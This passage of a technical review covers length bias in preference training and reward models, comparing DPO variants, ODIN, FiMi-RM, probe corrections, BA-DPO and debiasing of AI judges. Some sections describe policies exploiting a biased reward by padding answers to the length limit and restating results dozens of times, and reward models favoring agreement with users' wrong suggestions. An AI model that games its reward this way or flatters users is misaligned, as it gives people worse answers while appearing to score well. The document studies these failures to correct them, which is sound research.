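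SamPO keeps the sums but makes them the same size. Let T be the length of the shorter answer. The method draws T tokens at random from each answer and computes

β · (sum of ρ_t over T tokens of y_w) − β · (sum of ρ_t over T tokens of y_l)

For answers of 300 and 200 tokens, it uses 200 tokens from each, so the uniform gain cancels again. Lu and colleagues prefer this to averaging because an average smooths out differences between tokens.

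LD-DPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, discounts only the surplus. It replaces the probability of an answer with

π̂(y | x) = (product of p_t for t ≤ T) · (product of p_t^κ for t > T)

where p_t is the probability of token t. The exponent κ, which the paper writes as α, lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and at κ = 0 the tokens after the shorter answer's length don't count at all. The best values were 0.3 for Llama 2 13B, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B, all in versions that already followed instructions. Ignoring the surplus altogether gave worse results, which suggests that it contained useful information.

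LD-DPO assumes that verbosity comes at the end of an answer. If a preferred 300-token solution reaches its result at token 280 and the rejected answer has 200 tokens, LD-DPO with κ = 0.5 halves the weight of the result because it comes after token 200. SamPO would include that token with probability 2/3.

### Which cause each loss addresses

The next table compares the losses on two tests. In the first, the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and every token gains 0.01. In the second, the 65-in-100 judge labels equally good answers, and the table gives the loss-minimizing preference for the longer answer, measured in each method's own reward.

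| Loss | Change in margin from the uniform gain | Preference for the longer answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | +0.10 | 0.62 |
| R-DPO, β = 0.1, α = 0.0062 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0 | 0.62 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 0 | 1.08 |
| SamPO, β = 0.1 | 0 | about 0.62 |
| LD-DPO, β = 0.1, κ = 0.5 | +0.05 | 0.62 |

Of these methods, only R-DPO corrects for the labels' bias toward longer answers. It keeps DPO's sum of token log-probability ratios, which the other methods change. SimPO even increases the bias's effect, because its margin term γ requires a larger gap between every preferred answer and the rejected one, and the preferred answer is more often the longer one.

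At the optimum, normalization can allow a larger change in the policy. If only the 300-token answer's log-ratio changes, DPO at β = 0.1 reaches its target when that log-ratio is 6.2, while length-normalized DPO at β = 5 reaches it at about 37. In practice, training stops well before either value, so the normalized losses shorten answers by slowing the policy's response to length.

Averaging, sampling and discounting also leave some incentive to postpone the end of an answer. A policy that is less likely to stop gives a lower probability to the end token in both answers. In standard DPO, this lowers both answers' scores equally, so the effect cancels. All three methods give the end token less weight in the longer answer, so the longer answer's score falls less.

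### How the methods compare

Three of these papers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several of the losses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. Lu and colleagues call R-DPO "length-normed DPO", although it uses a length penalty rather than an average.

| Study | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | – | – |
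| Lu and colleagues | 23.2% | 27.4% | 31.3% | 32.0% | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 40.2% | 41.1% | 39.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% |

Each group's method came first in its own study. SimPO was 4.4 points ahead of DPO in the first study, 8.1 ahead in the second and 1.1 behind in the third. Meng and colleagues had Llama write new answers to the UltraFeedback prompts and tuned each method, while the other two groups used the dataset's existing answers. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of κ for their method, LD-DPO, but list a single setting for each of the others, which probably gave LD-DPO an advantage. R-DPO beat DPO in all three studies, though by less than a point in two.

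Shorter answers were not reliably better. In tests by Lu and colleagues on Tülu 2 13B, only SamPO improved on DPO's win rate, although it shortened answers the least. The model's answers averaged 262 tokens before preference training and 372 after DPO, which had a win rate of 15.0%. Answers averaged 339 tokens with SamPO, 283 with a scaled version of averaging, and 250 with R-DPO, and the win rates were 17.6%, 14.5% and 13.4%, respectively.

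SimPO could also shorten answers far too much. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO and 113 for SamPO. One answer was just "Sure!" where the preferred answer had offered to provide links. GPT-4 still chose SimPO's answers over the reference policy's 78.9% of the time, so the win rate did little to reveal the problem. On the Reddit summaries, SimPO's win rate was only 33.3%. SimPO's answers probably became so short because a few predictable words can have a high average probability, and SimPO has no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

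Lu and colleagues also report the only human evaluation among these comparisons. A team of 30 annotators judged answers from a 72-billion-parameter model in reading comprehension, reasoning and role-play. They accepted 78.2% of answers after SamPO, 72.0% after DPO and 70.0% before either method was applied. The largest gain over DPO was in reasoning, from 73.3% to 83.6%. These judgments are better evidence of quality than an AI evaluator's win rate, but they provide little information about verbosity because the annotators only marked answers as acceptable or incorrect.

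### What recent open models use

Those comparisons all date from 2024 and mostly involve models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Since then, length-normalized DPO has become common in open training recipes, mainly through Tülu 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the normalized loss the OLMo setting. Ettinger and colleagues used this loss with β = 5 for Olmo 3's 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. They varied the learning rate and the number of pairs but kept β fixed, and found that training past a certain point, which differed between tasks, made results worse.

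Studies that compare datasets have also used length-normalized DPO. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) uses it with β = 5, as Tülu 3's developers recommend. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) does so for most of its models, including versions of Apertus, SmolLM and Instella. It also describes standard DPO as "inherently length-normalized", which is true only in the sense that the reference policy cancels the usual fall in log-probability with length; DPO still sums the log-ratios over tokens.

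*LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small open models from Liquid AI, uses a broader normalized loss with two parts. One compares the chosen and rejected answers, as in length-normalized DPO, and can include a target margin like SimPO's. The other acts on each answer's own reward, which helps keep the probabilities of both answers from drifting.

Olmo 3 also shows why a developer may need more than length normalization. Its loss already divided by length, but the judge's preference for longer answers remained in the labels, so Ettinger and colleagues also filtered their chat data by length gap.

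## Reward models with a separate length component

R-DPO subtracts a fixed penalty per token, and the developer has to choose its size. A developer who trains a separate reward model can instead fit the effect of length from the preference labels, then leave that estimate out of the reward used to train the policy.

### Two heads on one network

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a reward model with a separate length component in *ODIN*, which later studies often use as a baseline. A reward model is usually a language model with a small output layer, called a head, that converts the network's final features into one score. An ordinary head computes the score as W · h, where h is the vector of features for a prompt and answer, and W is a vector of weights. ODIN has two heads on the same features, one for quality, r_Q = W_Q · h, and one for length, r_L = W_L · h. It trains them together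 with three losses.

The ranking loss is the usual one, applied to the sum of the two scores:

L_rank = −E[log σ(r_Q(x, y_w) + r_L(x, y_w) − r_Q(x, y_l) − r_L(x, y_l))]

The length loss uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1:

L_length = |ρ(r_Q, |y|)| − ρ(r_L, |y|)

Each training step calculates ρ over all the answers in the batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no linear correlation with the number of tokens |y| and the length score has a perfect linear correlation with it.

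The orthogonality loss is

L_orth = |W_Q · W_L|

The orthogonality loss is zero when the two weight vectors are at right angles, so that moving the features along the length direction leaves the quality score unchanged. The length loss is still not redundant, because features in perpendicular directions can rise and fall together across answers, which makes the two scores correlate.

The full loss is the ranking loss plus λ_L times the length loss plus λ_O times the orthogonality loss. Chen and colleagues set both constants to 1 and compute the length loss separately for chosen and rejected answers. They also normalize the weight vectors, because otherwise a quality head with all its weights at zero would minimize the length and orthogonality losses. After training, they discard the length head and use reinforcement learning to maximize r_Q alone.

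To fit the labels of the 65-in-100 judge from the earlier example, the two heads' score differences must add up to 0.62. The length loss favors putting all 0.62 in the length head and none in the quality head, so discarding the length head removes the bias. But if the 0.62 came from useful detail, discarding the length head would remove the credit for that detail, because ODIN, like a score-against-length curve, assumes that quality is unrelated to length.

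### What ODIN changed

Chen and colleagues trained ODIN and an ordinary reward model from Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length was 0.42 for the ordinary model and 0.008 for ODIN. The Pearson correlation for ODIN was −0.03. ODIN was slightly less accurate on held-out comparisons, at 69.2% compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model.

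The results look less favorable when the test set is split by length. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Combining that share with a reward model's accuracy on each subset gives a rough estimate of how often the model chose the longer answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, rejected answer longer | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
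| ODIN without the orthogonality loss | 83.3% | 44.8% | 74% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |

ODIN still picks the longer answer more often than people do, even though its rewards have almost no correlation with length. This is probably because the correlation is computed across answers to many prompts, while each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and rewards of 1.00 and 1.50, and the answers to another have 300 and 400 tokens and rewards of 0.75 and 1.25. Length and reward have zero correlation across the four answers, yet the longer answer's reward is 0.50 higher on both prompts.

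Lamparth and colleagues re-tested Huang and colleagues' score-against-length curve on five reward models. With AlpacaEval answers pooled across prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models favored shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

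Chen and colleagues compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths, so that an evaluator's length bias could not determine the result. They trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning method, and plotted each policy's score from GPT-4 against its average answer length. Above 210 tokens, the best ODIN policies scored higher than the best ordinary ones at every length. (Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens.) This was despite a wider search over training settings for the ordinary policies, which included a cap on the reward and a penalty per token. The token penalty helped, but less than ODIN. Chen and colleagues point out that the relationship between reward and length keeps changing as the policy's answers change, which makes a fixed penalty hard to set. Raising the KL penalty also kept answers short, but the policies then improved less.

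Eight college students also compared ODIN policies with policies trained on the ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. They preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths, around 220, 238 and 265 tokens, and the margin grew with length. This is the best evidence for ODIN because length can't explain the result. But the study was small, with 60 prompts at each length, and the researchers had selected the policies as the best of many.

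Later tests by other groups have been less favorable. When Bu and colleagues re-implemented ODIN on WebGPT, its policy did no better than the uncorrected one. Lamparth and colleagues note that Bu and colleagues compared the policies at a fixed training step instead of at equal length. ODIN's answers averaged 206 tokens, 21% fewer than the uncorrected policy's 261. If GPT-4o, the evaluator, favors longer answers, the near-tie could hide a real improvement. The result therefore neither contradicts nor supports the original claim, which was about answers of equal length. In *RRM*, ODIN raised the length-controlled win rate but lowered the raw one.

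### Why a straight line misses part of the bias

The length loss in ODIN penalizes only a linear correlation, and a reward can depend heavily on length without having one. Suppose a reward model gives answers of 50 tokens no bonus and gives all longer answers a bonus of 1.0. The best straight line through these bonuses removes some of the bias and adds some of its own:

| Tokens | Bonus | Straight line | Left after subtracting the line |
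|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 250 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The last column has a Pearson correlation of zero with length, but a 100-token answer still has an advantage of 0.8 over a 50-token one, which multiplies its odds by about 3,000 at the exact optimum with β = 0.1. It also has an advantage of 0.6 over a 250-token answer, although the original bonus was the same for both. Chen and colleagues cite ODIN's near-zero rank correlations as a sign that it removes more than a linear trend, but Spearman's rank correlation is also zero in this example.

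Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a curve of roughly this shape in a real reward model. The reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. Their method, FiMi-RM, learns the curve with a second, much smaller network:

- Train an ordinary reward model r with the ranking loss and let it pick up the length bias.
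- Freeze it and train the small network f to predict its scores from the number of tokens alone. The loss is −|ρ(r, f)|, so f learns whichever curve correlates best with the reward.
- Train the reward model again on the ranking loss plus |ρ(r, f)|, which penalizes any correlation with that curve. Every eight steps, switch between training the reward model and training f, because the curve changes as the reward model does.

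The small network has no access to the answer's text, so it can learn only the part of the reward that length predicts. Zhao and colleagues note in their 2025 preprint that it therefore can't fully reproduce the reward. To make curves easy to fit, the method first converts the token count |y| into 32 numbers, sin(|y|/10000^(2j/32)) and cos(|y|/10000^(2j/32)) for j from 0 to 15. Some of these numbers change quickly with length and others slowly.

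The loss can detect a curved relationship between reward and length, even though it uses Pearson correlation, because it compares the reward with f instead of with length itself. Of all functions of length, the average reward at each length correlates best with the reward. If even this function is uncorrelated with the reward, the average reward is the same at every length. In the example above, f would learn the last column, and the penalty would then push the reward model to remove it.

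Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They used each reward model to relabel another 8,000 pairs, then trained a policy on those pairs with DPO. They used AlpacaEval to compare each policy with the model it started from. The next table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first column is again calculated from the accuracies on pairs where the chosen answer was longer and on pairs where the rejected answer was longer. People chose the longer answer in 59% of the pairs whose answers differed in length.

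| Reward model | Picks the longer answer | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 64% | 57.7% | 62.9% | 227 |
| ODIN | 63% | 58.9% | 63.2% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 58% | 62.2% | 67.3% | 174 |

FiMi-RM's policy had the highest raw win rate and the shortest answers, so its gain doesn't depend on the length adjustment. With Gemma 2 9B, it gained only about 2 points over the ordinary reward model on both win rates, with answers 29% shorter. ODIN made little difference in the Qwen test, another weak result for it outside the original experiments.

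Zhao and colleagues don't compare their method with its closest competitor, the method of Huang and colleagues, which can follow a curve by fitting straight lines to neighboring points. Because it uses straight lines, they group it with methods that assume a linear relationship. The two methods remove much the same thing, so testing one against the other would have shown whether retraining the reward model is worth the extra work.

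FiMi-RM can also overcorrect for length. The Gemma reward model picked the longer answer in about 55% of pairs, below the human rate of 59%. In the preprint's test of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, overall accuracy fell from 70.7% to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues argue that such losses come from no longer favoring longer answers, a shortcut that gives the right result whenever people preferred the longer answer. They also acknowledge that people may really prefer more detailed answers, in which case a correlation of zero between reward and length is the wrong target.

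### Reward models that prefer short wrong answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found overcorrection in widely used reward models. They tested four recent models, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model. Developers had curated the recent models' training data to remove a preference for longer answers.

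The test used grade-school math problems, whose answers are easy to check. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tried each problem 100 times, and Fein and colleagues kept one correct solution and one wrong one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. They then had the same model expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether it sees the original or the longer version of the correct solution.

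None of the five did. The DeBERTa model had the classic bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance on the original solutions but usually preferred the correct solution once it was longer. Several of the recent models had the opposite bias and were more likely to rank the wrong solution above the correct one when the correct one was long. Padding makes an answer worse, but a padded correct solution should still rank above a wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the curated data, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by retraining a model without the curation.

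Their own correction changes a finished reward model's internal features. They take the features h of many long correct solutions and many short ones, subtract the short average from the long average, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, called a probe, that represents verbosity. For each new answer, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

The value used for length is α = 1, which completely removes the component of h along p. If the head is linear with weights W, the reward changes by −α(p · h)(W · p). The factor W · p is positive if the reward model favors verbosity and negative if it penalizes verbosity, so the same procedure corrects either bias, and the developer does not need to know which one is present.

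The correction narrowed the gap between long and short correct solutions without lowering accuracy on the short ones. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues report that the corrected models are not significantly worse, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points. Although the probe came only from math solutions, it cut the DeBERTa model's rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on this benchmark. For one Skywork model that penalized verbosity, it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31.

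They also tried best-of-64 selection, where a model writes 64 answers and the reward model picks one. This is closer to how a policy exploits a reward. On new math problems, the average size of the correlation between reward and length within each prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval prompts, the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models. But they built new probes from AlpacaEval answers for that test instead of reusing the math ones, so a developer should probably not expect one probe to work everywhere.

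Some biases don't correspond to a single direction. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred agreeing with it in 24% to 63% of cases, although each had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this bias, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused other problems. Fein and colleagues also found a weaker preference for the writing styles of particular language models. They expect a linear correction to work poorly on it too, because style is mixed up with content.

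### A correction that made answers grow or shrink

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when a policy trains for a long time on a partly corrected score. They used competition mathematics problems, where a program can check each answer. They froze a critic, a network that PPO trains to predict whether a solution will be correct, and used its prediction as the only reward for a 4-billion-parameter model.

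This critic favored short answers. Part of that preference was justified, because long solutions in the data were more often wrong. But among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, the score still fell as length increased (correlation −0.43). Li and colleagues estimated the bias separately for correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two. Separating length from quality this way requires answers that can be checked, so developers can't do it for open-ended questions.

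They trained four policies, removing a different amount of the estimated bias from the reward for each. The first column below is the typical size of the correction among answers to one problem, divided by the score gap between right and wrong answers. Accuracy is on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Strength of the correction | Change in answer length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
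|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% (full curve) | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Answers shrank by about 35% without a correction and grew by about 34% with the full correction. The full correction briefly produced the highest accuracy, above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained on checked answers, but later produced the lowest. By the end, 97% of the training answers in that run hit the length limit, and a typical answer stated its result 68 times, compared with about twice at the start. The run with the 16% correction lasted only 141 steps, compared with 220 and 257 for the two stronger corrections, so it may be less of a good compromise than the table suggests.

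Li and colleagues stopped the drift by replacing the corrected score with a reward of 1 if that score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Raising the score of an answer already above the threshold therefore earns no extra reward. Over three runs of more than 300 steps, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value. With the threshold alone, and no length correction in the score, answers shrank by 20% in 100 steps.

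The thresholded reward also became less accurate as the policy changed. By step 300, it was accepting about 5 percentage points more answers than were correct. This method suits mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, better than open-ended writing, where better answers should usually earn more reward. Li and colleagues ran each correction strength only once. A KL penalty might have limited the drift in either direction, but they did not use one.

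### The cost of separating length from quality

ODIN and FiMi-RM add a training stage that ordinary DPO doesn't need. They add little computation within that stage, because ODIN's second head is one more vector of weights and FiMi-RM's extra network takes only a number as input. The developer can still use DPO afterwards by relabeling existing pairs with the corrected reward model, as Zhao and colleagues did. A developer who already has a reward model can build a probe from a few hundred prompts without retraining anything.

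A separate head or curve works only for a feature that the developer has named and can measure. Tokens, headings and bold phrases are easy to count, but Chen and colleagues tested ODIN only on length and left other biases to future work. Bias substitution remains possible, since the length loss doesn't stop the quality head from rewarding lists or a confident tone.

The reward model also learns this separation from answers that existed before the policy was trained. In Li and colleagues' run with the full correction, the share of answers that finished within the length limit fell from 36% at step 80 to 2% at step 250. The critic had been trained on very few answers of this kind, and it became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that even a perfect result on old answers can't rule out such failures.

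A developer can refit a length curve on the policy's new answers without collecting more preference labels, because the curve needs only token counts and reward scores. But if the new answers are longer because they are better, the refitted curve will also remove the reward for that improvement.

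## Estimating the judge's bias as a parameter during training

ODIN and FiMi-RM learn the effect of length from the preference labels, but both need a separate reward model. Ferrara and colleagues instead estimate the bias inside DPO, with a method called bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO). It adds a parameter to the loss for how strongly the annotators favor some attribute, and trains it together with the policy. The developer discards the parameter after training.

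### One extra number in the loss

The developer first declares an attribute that a program can read from each answer. As in the identifiability theorem, δ(y) marks whether an answer has the attribute, and θ_k is the bias that annotator k adds to its reward. Putting this biased reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives

L_BA-DPO = −E[log σ(m + b)], where b = θ_k · (δ(y_w) − δ(y_l))

Here m is again the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If every θ_k is zero, this is ordinary DPO. The new term replaces R-DPO's length penalty, but its size is learned during training and the attribute can be something other than length.

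The weight of each pair in the policy's gradient changes from σ(−m) to σ(−m − b). A pair therefore counts for less when the bias favors the winning answer and for more when it favors the losing one, as with R-DPO's penalty. If both answers have the attribute, or neither does, the pair counts as it would in DPO. Each step also raises θ_k when the answer with the attribute wins and lowers it when that answer loses.

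Suppose the 65-in-100 judge labels pairs of equally good answers, and let m now be the implicit reward of the longer answer minus that of the shorter one. Both m and θ start at zero, and the labels push each of them in proportion to

0.65 − σ(m + θ)

The push stops once m + θ reaches 0.62, however the two numbers divide it between them. The policy depends entirely on that division:

| Bias parameter θ | Policy's preference m | Factor on the odds of the longer answer, at β = 0.1 |
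|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | about 490 |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | about 22 |
| 0.52 | 0.10 | about 2.7 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the labels for and against the longer answer balance, and the policy learns no preference for either length. The labels also balanced with R-DPO's penalty at a gap of 100 tokens.

For this to happen, θ has to reach 0.62 before the policy has changed much. Ferrara and colleagues give θ a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.0000005 for the network when they train all its weights. With their optimizer, θ can move by roughly 0.01 per step, so it can get most of the way to 0.62 early in a run of 1,000 steps.

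### A test with planted biases

Ferrara and colleagues planted a bias in their data so that they would know how much there was to remove. They took 7,177 answer pairs from UltraFeedback and added signatures with first names that suggest both a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs. On average, they favored women's names and names associated with Black Americans by about 1.0 in log-odds each. About a fifth of the pairs showed the same answer under two different names, so quality could not affect the votes on those pairs.

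The reference policy, based on the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave women's names a probability of about 0.50. DPO raised this to 0.96, while BA-DPO with a single parameter per attribute ended at 0.55. Across both attributes and both models tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shifts that DPO caused. A reward model scored BA-DPO's answers about as highly as DPO's after the signatures were removed.

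This test favored BA-DPO, because the simulated annotators voted by the same formula that BA-DPO assumes. The results also look weaker in the signatures that the policy writes. Ferrara and colleagues measured the probability of every name in their list, but sampling favors the few most likely names. In sampled answers from the small model, the share of women's names was 61% for the reference policy, 100% for DPO and 74% for BA-DPO, so BA-DPO removed about two thirds of the shift. For names associated with Black Americans, the shares were 79%, 100% and 91%, so it removed less than half.

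Further tests show that the correction depends on θ changing before the policy does. The 8B model was trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. When Ferrara and colleagues tried LoRA on the small model with a learning rate four times as high, the share of the shift removed fell from 93% to 72% for women's names and from 84% to 55% for the other attribute. θ ended at almost the same value for women's names, but by then the policy had absorbed part of the bias.

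The other test gave each of MultiPref's 227 annotators a separate parameter. Each annotator's votes updated only that annotator's parameter, so the average of the parameters moved slowly, and the method removed only 17% of the length increase from DPO. Scrambling the annotators' identities gave nearly the same result. A shared average with an individual adjustment for each annotator worked about as well as one parameter for everyone, because every vote updates the shared average.

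### Keeping the starting rate or choosing a target

The identifiability theorem implies that the labels determine only the sum m + θ, so by default, how often the trained policy shows the attribute depends on where training starts. Training begins at the reference policy with θ at zero, and because θ absorbs the labels' preference, the policy roughly keeps its original rate. The 8B reference policy gave women's names a probability of 0.465, and after BA-DPO training the probability was 0.49.

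For length, this default treats the judge's whole preference as bias, which is right only in the padding world.

A developer can instead choose a target rate, convert it to a reward as described earlier, and train towards it with a fixed offset. Ferrara and colleagues used this to repair the small DPO policy that gave women's names a probability of 0.96. They had it answer new prompts, made copies of the answers that differed only in one attribute of the name, and trained on each pair in both orders. With an offset b, the loss for a pair is

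−log σ(m + b) − log σ(−m − b)

This is smallest at m = −b, so the offset alone determines what the policy learns, and no annotator has to label anything. The calculated offset lowered the probability only to 0.74, because training stopped short of that minimum. Enlarging the offset to compensate brought the average across three repaired policies to 0.50. As noted earlier, length has no obviously fair rate and no edit of this kind.

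### Length in human labels

Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref to test with real annotators. They declared length as the attribute, again with a cutoff of 1.5 times as many words. Since nobody knows how much longer the answers should have become, they also measured what each policy had learned about length.

They set aside some of the human judgments and checked how often the policy's implicit reward was higher for the answer the person chose. The held-out gap is this accuracy on pairs that differ in the attribute, minus the accuracy on pairs that don't. When the attribute is length, a positive gap means the policy predicts people's choices better when one answer is much longer, which suggests it has learned to favor length. A gap near zero suggests it hasn't. A negative gap means the policy does worse on those pairs, a sign that it now leans towards the shorter answer.

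| Policy | Tokens, 0.5B | Lengthening removed | Held-out gap | Tokens, 8B | Lengthening removed | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | – | – | 310 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0% | 0.13 | 378 | 0% | 0.09 |
| BA-DPO, one parameter | 341 | 45% | 0.02 | 344 | 50% | 0.03 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | 77% | −0.04 | 317 | 89% | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 0.09 | 383 | −7% | 0.06 |

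R-DPO reduced lengthening the most, but it reversed the preference for longer answers. On pairs past the length cutoff, DPO's implicit reward picked the longer answer an estimated 80% of the time, BA-DPO's 56% and R-DPO's 43%, compared with 73% for people. The three model rates are inferred from accuracies in an earlier set of 0.5B runs, assuming the policies' other errors are unrelated to length. SamPO made answers longer than DPO did, which fits the earlier point that SamPO doesn't correct the labels' bias.

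R-DPO's results depend heavily on the size of its penalty. At α = 0.02, the original paper's value, the small model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens, less than half the reference policy's length. On pairs that differed clearly in length, its implicit reward agreed with people only 28.7% of the time. As calculated earlier, this α overcorrects heavily when answers differ by hundreds of tokens. The share of answers with Markdown rose to 0.70, compared with 0.62 for DPO, even after adjusting for answer length. Ferrara and colleagues see this increase as a case of the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe, though the result comes from a single training run.

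BA-DPO's main advantage here is not having to choose a penalty in advance. A smaller α might also have brought R-DPO's gap close to zero, but the published comparison includes only these two values.

It is less clear why BA-DPO removed only half the lengthening when its gap was so small. One likely reason is its cutoff at 1.5 times as many words. Ferrara and colleagues give people's preference for length at several cutoffs, and those figures imply that the longer answer also won about 65% of judgments when it was 1.25 to 1.5 times as long. BA-DPO treats these pairs as equal in length, so the policy can still learn from them that longer is better. Some of the remaining length may also be useful detail.

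A gap of zero also doesn't prove that the correction was the right size. If longer answers really are better, a good policy should predict people's choices more accurately when the lengths differ. The quality scores can't show whether the correction was the right size, because they all come from one reward model that gave higher scores to longer answers. At 8B, it ranked the policies almost exactly by length.

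When Ferrara and colleagues declared Markdown as the bias instead of length, BA-DPO reduced the gap from 0.07 to less than 0.01 in the small model and by about half in the larger one. DPO had barely changed how often the policies used Markdown, even though people favored Markdown about as strongly as they favored length. A developer who only counted answers with Markdown would therefore have missed the bias in the implicit reward.

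Bias on an attribute that the developer doesn't declare stays in the policy and can weaken the correction for a declared attribute. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only gender in the planted test, the probability of names associated with Black Americans stayed at 0.99. The method also removed just 28% of the shift towards women's names, because the policy had concentrated on names associated with Black women.

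### When one AI judge supplies every label

MultiPref's labels come from people and the planted votes came from a formula, so we can only infer that BA-DPO would work on an AI judge's labels. Having only one judge is not itself an obstacle, because one shared parameter worked as well as many. The harder problem is deciding how much of the judge's preference for length to count as bias.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the same ambiguity in rankings built from 48 sets of real verdicts, and 26 times as many comparisons did not reduce it. The verdicts did determine the bias parameter when each piece of content appeared in a terse and an elaborate version that shared one quality score.

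A developer could estimate θ from such pairs and hold it fixed while training on the rest of the data, but the estimate depends on how the longer version is worded. GPT-4o-mini preferred answers with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration in 100% of equal-content pairs, yet it penalized obvious filler. A single length parameter can't represent both reactions.

A verdict of 100% also has no finite log-odds, so θ would keep growing throughout fitting. Fixing θ at a very large value would give almost no weight to pairs that the longer answer won and full weight to pairs it lost, which would teach the policy to write short answers. The developer could reduce this risk by using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts, or by capping θ.

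Xu and colleagues also propose a safeguard that uses a few trusted labels. The developer applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more labels, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials per label count, although those trials reused only 60 sets of answers. With 40 labels, it allowed a useful correction only 59% of the time. The check is worthwhile because a wrong correction can make a ranking worse. On a set of summaries where longer ones tended to get higher human ratings, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the ranking found from 52% to 43%.

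If the goal is to match people, θ should measure only the difference between the judge's preference for length and theirs. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimate such differences with a regression that models the judge's score as a multiple of the human score plus a weighted sum of attributes such as length and bold text. All six of their judges gave long answers less credit than people did. For these judges θ should be negative, and removing their preference for length would move their scores further from people's.

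This conflicts with *PRIMEAPE*, in which GPT-4o-mini, one of the same six judges, chose the longer answer more often than people did. The regression compares answers with the same judge score and similar other attributes, while *PRIMEAPE* counts choices. If the judge's score is a noisy measure of what people want, the regression will also make the judge appear to undervalue anything else people like, including length. Maia Polo and colleagues describe their estimates as associations, not causal effects. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used deliberately edited answers instead and found that AI evaluators differed most from people on length and vagueness. So a developer can't assume even the sign of θ without testing the judge on the kind of answers it will label.

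The estimate also applies to only one judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of verbosity bias ranges from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for MiniMax, so changing the judge means estimating θ again. Adding more judges wouldn't provide the missing standard, because judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates about 3.5 for ten judges.

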